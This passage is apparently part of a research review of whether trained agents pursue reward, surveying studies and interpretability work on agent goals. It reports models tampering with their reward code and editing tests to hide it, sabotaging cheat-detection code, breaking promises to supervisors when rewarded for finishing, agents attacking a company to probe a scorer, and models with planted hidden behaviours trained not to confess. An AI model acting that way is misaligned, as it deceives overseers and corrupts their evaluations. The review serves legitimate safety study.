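A stricter question is whether the result comes from reinforcement learning itself or from the model imitating stories about badly behaved AI. One way to find out would be to repeat the study with a model whose training data contained nothing about AI.

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, looked for reward tampering. They trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious misbehaviour. An early task rewarded agreeing with a user's politics, and a later one rewarded altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. They then gave the model access to code that supposedly computed its reward, which they had not trained it to edit.

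The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14 per cent. In 7 of these, it also altered the tests that could have revealed the change. A model without the special training never tampered in 100,000 trials. Turner reports tampering in 8 of about 33,000 trials, which is closer to the 7 cases with concealment than to the total of 45. By either count, a model that reliably preferred reward would have tampered far more often. However, the experiment shows that training on milder misbehaviour can lead to tampering that developers never rewarded.

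In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a more realistic case. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on tasks from the company's real training programme where those cheats worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in other settings. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

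They then repeated the training but told the model that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated on nearly every task where it could, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The same cheats earned reward in both versions, but what the model learned from them depended partly on what it had been told about cheating. This supports Turner's view that a reward does not specify a goal by itself. We cannot tell from the study whether either model wanted reward.

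### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that tries to do what its developers want will act like one that tries to satisfy its grader, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and at OpenAI, distinguished the two by changing what a model believed. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Unlike Turner's definition, this one requires the model to represent the grader in some way.

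The researchers began with trivial matters of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. They generated thousands of articles, memos and other documents describing a world in which the grader preferred one style and users preferred the other. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed, then gave both copies programming tasks. The documents described only what users and the grader preferred, so the copies had no examples of a model's behaviour to imitate.

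Their measure is the difference

R(grader prefers single, users prefer double) − R(grader prefers double, users prefer single)

where R is the rate at which a copy uses single quotation marks. If the first copy uses them 80 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the difference is 50 percentage points in favour of the grader. A model that followed its users would have a negative score.

The opposing preferences were necessary because, when earlier documents described only one party's preference, models inferred that everyone else shared it. A model that aimed to please its developers might then adopt the grader's preferred style on the assumption that the developers liked it too.

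To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly suggested that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The original model had already favoured the grader, and the researchers think their training did not fully remove this preference.

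They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in reinforcement learning and before any safety training. The preference for the grader, averaged over 14 sets of tasks, grew as training continued, while choices between the other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short programming tasks but uncertain on some others.

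Another experiment involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needed that tool to finish its work. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table gives the rates at which they broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
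|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

When the late version believed that the grader rewarded finishing, its odds of breaking the promise were about 68 times higher, compared with only about twice as high for the early version. Part of the late version's honesty therefore seems to have depended on what it thought would earn reward. A second task, involving falsifying reports, gave a similar result.

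This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a language model more sensitive to its grader, but it does not meet Turner's test. When the model chooses between quotation marks, it completes the task either way. In the promise experiment, the grader rewards finishing the task, so aiming at reward and aiming at the task both favour finishing it. To find a reward optimiser, we would need to offer reward for leaving the task undone. The method also can't show whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or for some other purpose.

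The study has other limits. It followed only one training run, and most of the tasks were short. Training a model on invented documents might also change more than the intended belief.

Two models from Redwood Research are closer to what Turner had in mind. They had learned to edit the files containing the tests through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Since those tests determined the reward, this was reward tampering in the ordinary sense as well as cheating on the task. One of the models had apparently learned something broader about pleasing graders, not just a narrow habit of editing tests. When Højmark and colleagues applied their method to it, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model, even though the documents never mentioned editing tests. For the other model, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

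### What a model writes about reward

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some of it mentions reward or graders. A sentence such as "To get higher reward, I should do this" could mean that the model wants reward for its own sake, but Turner lists several other readings. The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating the way AI systems talk in the texts it has read. It may also want reward as a means to something else. Turner's 2022 argument was against expecting systems that want reward for its own sake, so the other readings don't contradict it.

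The opposite mistake is also possible. Højmark and colleagues tested two versions of o3 and found written reasoning about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of the transcripts, but final actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. At least 7 per cent of the transcripts must therefore contain such an action without such reasoning. In another case, a model chose what users wanted and wrote that this was what graders would reward. Someone who saw only the choice would have thought the model was serving the users.

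We can learn more by asking what the model would have done if it had believed something else, as Højmark and colleagues did, but this is rarely possible after a real incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the research organisation METR, they judged that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" understanding how an automated scorer worked rather than stealing answer keys, though their analysis relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. They also found that some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to get information for the group, which is hard to explain if each agent wanted only its own reward.

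### Reward as evidence of value

So far, we have treated reward either as something that shapes an agent or as something the agent wants. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) proposes a third role. He argues that reward signals in people and animals are evidence of value, just as signals from the retina are evidence of distance. When we use retinal signals to judge how far away a tree is, our judgement is about the tree, not the retina.

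His proposal is meant to solve a puzzle about what reward corresponds to in people. Reward has to be simple enough to come from innate signals, such as the taste of sugar, and it also has to be what people ultimately pursue. If reward is only the innate signal, then science and love are just means of triggering it, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that triggers it directly. If reward is the achievement of goals people have acquired, we have to explain how they acquired those goals, which seems to require an earlier reward.

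De Font-Reaulx therefore separates the signal from what he calls basic value, a quantity that the mind tries to estimate and that guides its choices. Basic value need not exist outside the mind. Someone can organise their life around holiness even if nothing in the world is holy. On this account, people can also revise their desires by thinking. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, before tasting one again gives them any new signal.

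On this view, a rational agent would not wirehead, because doing so would give it misleading evidence about what it cares about. Cohen and colleagues conclude the opposite because their agent starts from a different position. De Font-Reaulx's agent already treats the signal as evidence of something else, whereas Cohen's has to learn whether it is, and can never rule out that the signal is all that matters. We can't tell from either argument which kind of agent a particular training method will produce.

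Designers can build in the first assumption. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a reward function as evidence of what its designer wants, given that the designer wrote it with certain training situations in mind. An agent that meets a type of terrain absent from training considers what else the designer might have wanted, rather than assuming the reward function is right about that terrain, and chooses a cautious route.

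De Font-Reaulx also shows that temporal-difference learning can still work if reward is only evidence. The main condition is that the signal must be right on average:

E[signal | s, a, s′] = u(s, a, s′)

Here u is the basic value of taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. Suppose eating an apple has a basic value of 1, but the signal is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The errors cancel out over time, so an agent that eats enough apples will learn the right value.

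Learning fails if the signal is systematically misleading. De Font-Reaulx describes an agent for which basic value depends on healthy eating but whose signal responds to sugar. If a doughnut has a basic value of −1 but always produces a signal of 2, the agent's estimate of that value will settle at 2, and eating more doughnuts will only confirm it. A grader that always approves the same bug would mislead a program in the same way, and the program could correct its estimate only with evidence from another source.

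## Can internal states be found by looking inside?

An agent that wants reward and one that treats reward as evidence of something else differ internally but can behave alike for a long time. Psychologists inferred maps and expectations from rats' behaviour, and Brown and Young fitted the value of "red" to their agents' choices, but in neither case had anyone located these states inside the learner.

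To find an internal state by looking inside, researchers must first measure it without relying on the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Then they must change it and check that the behaviour changes as they predicted. A car shows why they need both steps. The speedometer needle closely follows the car's speed, but pushing the needle round with a finger doesn't make the car go faster. Cutting the fuel line stops the car, but this doesn't show that the fuel line held information about where the driver was going.

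### Place cells

In 1971, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported that some neurons in a rat's hippocampus fired mainly when the rat was in one part of its enclosure. Different cells responded to different places. These "place cells" were a large part of O'Keefe and Nadel's evidence for their claim that Tolman's map was something in the brain. In 1993, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton recorded many place cells at once and used their activity to estimate where the rat was.

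The early interventions were crude. In 1982, Richard Morris and colleagues put rats in a pool of cloudy water with a platform hidden just below the surface. Rats with a damaged hippocampus had great difficulty learning where the platform was, but could swim to one they could see. This shows that the hippocampus is necessary for learning the location, but it doesn't show what hippocampal activity represents.

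In a 2020 study, Nick Robinson and colleagues trained mice to lick for a reward at a certain point in a virtual corridor and identified place cells that were active there. When the researchers used a laser to activate a few of these cells while the mice were elsewhere in the corridor, the mice tended to lick as if they had reached the reward point.

In 2013, Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster found that before a rat set off for food at a remembered spot, its place cells often fired in a rapid sequence that traced a path there. The sequence resembles a plan more than a signal of the rat's current location, but recordings alone cannot show that the rat used it to choose its path.

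In *About Behaviorism* (1974), Skinner wrote that his science left gaps in time, because an animal may act long after the events that explain its action. He expected physiologists to fill these gaps one day by describing what the events had changed inside the animal. He thought this would make the explanation more complete without overturning the laws relating an animal's history to its behaviour.

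Place cells don't refute Skinner, because a rat's experience in a room helps determine which of its cells fire where. But Robinson and colleagues could predict the licking only because they knew which place the cells represented. The cells' positions in the brain and their firing rates alone would not have led to that prediction.

### Plans in a Sokoban player

Artificial networks are much easier to examine than brains because researchers can record and change every number in them. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Each level had four boxes on an 8 by 8 board, and a careless push could make it impossible to finish. The network learned by model-free reinforcement learning, without being given a model of the game. It solved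 more levels when it had extra time before its first move. This suggested that it planned, but learned rules of thumb might have had the same effect.

The network has three layers, each of which computes 32 numbers, called activations, for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning agent would use these activations to represent the direction from which it will next step onto each square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Either value could also be "never". The correct values depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers ran it for 3,000 episodes and worked them out afterwards.

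They then trained linear probes to predict these answers from the activations. A linear probe only multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so it can't do much planning of its own. The smallest probes each had 160 weights (32 activations times five possible answers). As a control, they trained similar probes on the board instead of the activations. The probes that used the activations did far better on new levels.

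Together, the answers for all the squares form arrows that usually connect the boxes to the targets. In the researchers' examples, the arrows spread forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and a longer route sometimes replaced one that would not work. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the arrows predicted its later moves more accurately.

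To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made edits of similar size using the weights of an untrained, random probe.

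| Layer edited | Agent's own route: trained probe | Agent's own route: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits often had a success rate of about 30 per cent, and some random probes did much better than others. Without this control, we would have overestimated how much the plans mattered. Even so, the difference from random edits is large enough to show that the agent acts on its plans.

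We learn less about the agent's goal from this result. After every successful edit, the agent took a different route but still got the boxes onto the targets. Whatever keeps it working towards a finished puzzle probably lies at least partly outside the plans that Bush and colleagues edited. They also had the advantage of a network whose layout matches the board square by square, which is rare.

### Moving the cheese inside a network

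Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for something closer to a goal. They examined one of the agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese placed in or near the top right corner of a maze. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. Three distances, including how far the cheese was from the point where the two paths divided, predicted its choice 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese".

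The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations. The researchers looked at these grids in different mazes and found 11 channels that were most active at the position of the cheese.

To check that the position of the cheese was what mattered, they replaced the activations in these channels with activations from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the dividing point in 11 per cent of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40 per cent when it was somewhere else. The channels therefore mainly affect behaviour through the position of the cheese, although the 11 per cent suggests that they also carry some other information.

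The researchers could also redirect the agent by raising a single activation out of 32,768. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. But they could not send it everywhere, and places far from its usual path to the top right were harder targets. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese that the researchers had not found.

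Mini and colleagues describe these channels as representing a goal. However, an agent that avoided cheese would also need to know where it was, so channels that track the cheese do not necessarily represent a goal. In another experiment, they recorded how the activations changed when cheese was present, then subtracted that change while the agent was in a maze. The agent became much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding the change a second time did not make it more likely to go there. If the change represented how much the agent wanted cheese, we might expect adding more of it to make the agent go to the cheese more often. The result fits better with a signal for where the cheese is, which other parts of the network use to approach it in some mazes but not in others.

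### Information that a probe can read but an edit can't change

A probe may also find information that the system does not use. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, to move through grids written as text. They trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The reconstructed maps were blurred, but on average they placed the goal less than two squares from its true position, even in the largest grids.

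These maps helped explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the true grid would have been right if the reconstructed map had been accurate. An observer who saw only the moves might have concluded that the model was not pursuing the goal, when it may have been pursuing it with an inaccurate map.

But when the researchers replaced activations in a single layer, at the kind of position their probes had read, the model's moves did not change. They could change its moves only by editing all layers together at certain positions in the text. The model may not use the information where the probe found it, or it may keep copies elsewhere that make up for the edit. The probe may also have computed some of the information itself. A linear probe identified only 39.1 per cent of the squares correctly in one set of grids, compared with 75.7 per cent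 for a more powerful probe.

### Searching for planted behaviour

The researchers in these studies already had a good idea of what they were looking for, but an auditor examining a new language model may not. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models with hidden behaviours and tested whether an AI investigator could identify the behaviours.

They began with a standard language model and 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. They planted each behaviour in two ways. In one, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In the other, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour, an idea inspired by *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 paper by Samuel Marks and colleagues. They then used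 two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In each test, it could chat with the model it was auditing and had at most one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time.

The best tools used the text the models produced, not their internals. In one, a helper model wrote many openings for the audited model to continue, outside the usual conversation format. This raised the success rate to 58 per cent. Another, which Marks and colleagues had introduced in a simpler form, made the audited model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. With a helper model, this method succeeded 53.2 per cent of the time.

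Tools that read or changed activations helped less, and their effect depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. When models were trained on documents and the weaker of the two methods was used to prevent confessions, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They made almost no difference for models trained on conversations. One tool, which altered activations to make models more honest, lowered the overall rate to 22.3 per cent.

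A tool can fail even when it provides good evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes used a tool too little, could not separate useful evidence from noise, or saw the evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion. A more skilled investigator might therefore learn more from the same activations.

The way researchers plant a behaviour can also affect what a tool finds. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 19 small models with harmless quirks. The logit lens, which shows what words a network's middle layers favour, revealed the quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Planting a behaviour carelessly can therefore damage a model and make the behaviour harder to read. Training on documents can make the behaviour easier to find, because it sometimes leaves traces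 in how a model processes unrelated text. So we can't assume that an auditor would do equally well with a goal that a model acquired in ordinary training.

### A model of the world recovered from choices

Under some conditions, we can prove without looking inside an agent that it contains certain information. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that is good enough at pursuing many different goals on request must contain a model that predicts the effects of its actions.

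The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. The probability that an action leads to a given result does not change over time. The agent has at least two actions, can get from any state to any other, and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. A goal is either a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

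The proof works by making the agent bet. Suppose a robot can push a stiff door that opens with probability 0.7, and we don't know this number (our example). We give the robot a choice of two goals. It can turn left and then push the door ten times so that it opens at most k times, or turn right and then push it ten times so that it opens more than k times. The robot can't control how often the door opens, so it should choose whichever result is more likely:

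| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

The robot switches from right to left when k reaches 7, so we can estimate that the door opens about 7 times in 10. We have learned this by watching only the robot's first move. By repeating the procedure for every action and every possible result, we can recover a model of the whole environment. If p is the true probability and p̂ is our estimate, the theorem guarantees that

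|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If p = 0.7 and the agent always does as well as possible, the error is at most 0.065 when n is 101 and at most about 0.02 when n is 1,001. The longer the goals an agent can handle, the more accurate its model must be. But an agent that only has to bring about the right state immediately after its first action needs no model. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure could recover the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even roughly.

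This gives Tolman some support, because an animal that could meet all these conditions would have to carry the information in a map. But Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that the model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent plans with it, so the animal might not consult its map. They recover the model entirely from behaviour, so their method does not meet our first criterion for finding a state. The theorem can't reveal a hidden goal either, because the experimenter can't interpret the agent's choice without knowing which goal it is pursuing.

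Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, relaxes some of the theorem's assumptions, extending it to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can only partly observe. The theorem's demand for competence at every goal is harder to meet. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, consider agents whose choices depend only on their present state and goal. They prove that if such an agent is less than optimal, it will fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore test an agent's knowledge of one action and result at a time, since it may know some parts of its environment well and others badly.

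### Dennett's view of goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that we are justified in attributing beliefs and goals to a system if this lets us predict its behaviour reliably, even if we haven't found them inside it. He called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. For example, we can predict many of a chess program's moves without seeing its code by assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win.

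Dennett once heard a programmer say that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". No part of the program contained a statement like this. The tendency came from many separate calculations, but the remark still helped predict how the program would play. Dennett thought this pattern of play was real and was enough to make the remark true.

If a goal is the outcome that a system's behaviour is organised to bring about, we can reasonably test for one by checking how well it predicts what the system does. Arghal and colleagues note that other researchers have turned this test into a measure. But the result depends on which situations we have tried. Before anyone moved the coin in CoinRun, the goals of getting the coin and going right predicted the agent's actions equally well.

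Even after looking inside an agent, we may still not know what it wants. Suppose we find a circuit that responds to yellow objects and steers the agent towards them, and the only yellow object in training was the cheese. The agent could want cheese, yellow things, or whatever ends the episode. Understanding the circuit lets us predict what the agent will do with a yellow brick, but "it wants cheese and mistakes the brick for it" fits the circuit as well as "it wants yellow things". To choose between them, we would have to see what else the agent does, such as whether it leaves the brick after a closer look.

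Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should rely much more on behavioural tests. An agent that fixes a bug properly can get the same score as one that hardcodes the test cases, so we need a test on which they would behave differently. Cherep and colleagues accept that researchers can learn how a behaviour arises by looking inside an agent, but argue that it is hard to turn such findings into descriptions of behaviour that hold in new environments.

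AuditBench's results partly support them, because the investigator did best when it had better ways of prompting the models. But someone has to think of the right situation to test, and a system may behave differently only in situations that are rare or impossible to stage. Internal evidence is most valuable in those cases, if researchers have checked it against behaviour in other cases.

### What would settle the question for one agent

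Suppose researchers want to know whether an agent like the one in CoinRun is trying to reach the coin or the right-hand end of the level. They might find activations that seem to represent its destination. They should first check that these activations, recorded before the agent sets off, predict where it will go in new levels where the coin is not at the end.

The researchers should then edit the activations to indicate a third place, which the agent has no habit of visiting. If the activations represent its goal, the agent should go there from different starting points, find another way if something blocks its path, and stay when it arrives. Random edits of the same size should not have this effect. If the researchers remove the activations, the agent should still be able to jump over obstacles but should no longer head for its old destination.

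If all these predictions came true, we could say what that agent's goal was, at least in levels like the ones tested. The maze network does not meet this standard, because researchers could redirect it to some places much more easily than others, and it also tracked the cheese in other ways. The edits to the Sokoban player changed how it reached an outcome without changing the outcome.

To test whether a language model is aiming at reward, researchers would need to find the activations that represent what the grader rewards, and change them without changing the model's beliefs about its task or its users. They would then give the model a task it could complete or abandon. If it completed the task when the edited activations represented a reward for completing it, and abandoned the task when they represented a reward for abandoning it, that would be strong evidence that the model was aiming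 at reward. If it completed the task in both cases, its goal would more likely be the task.
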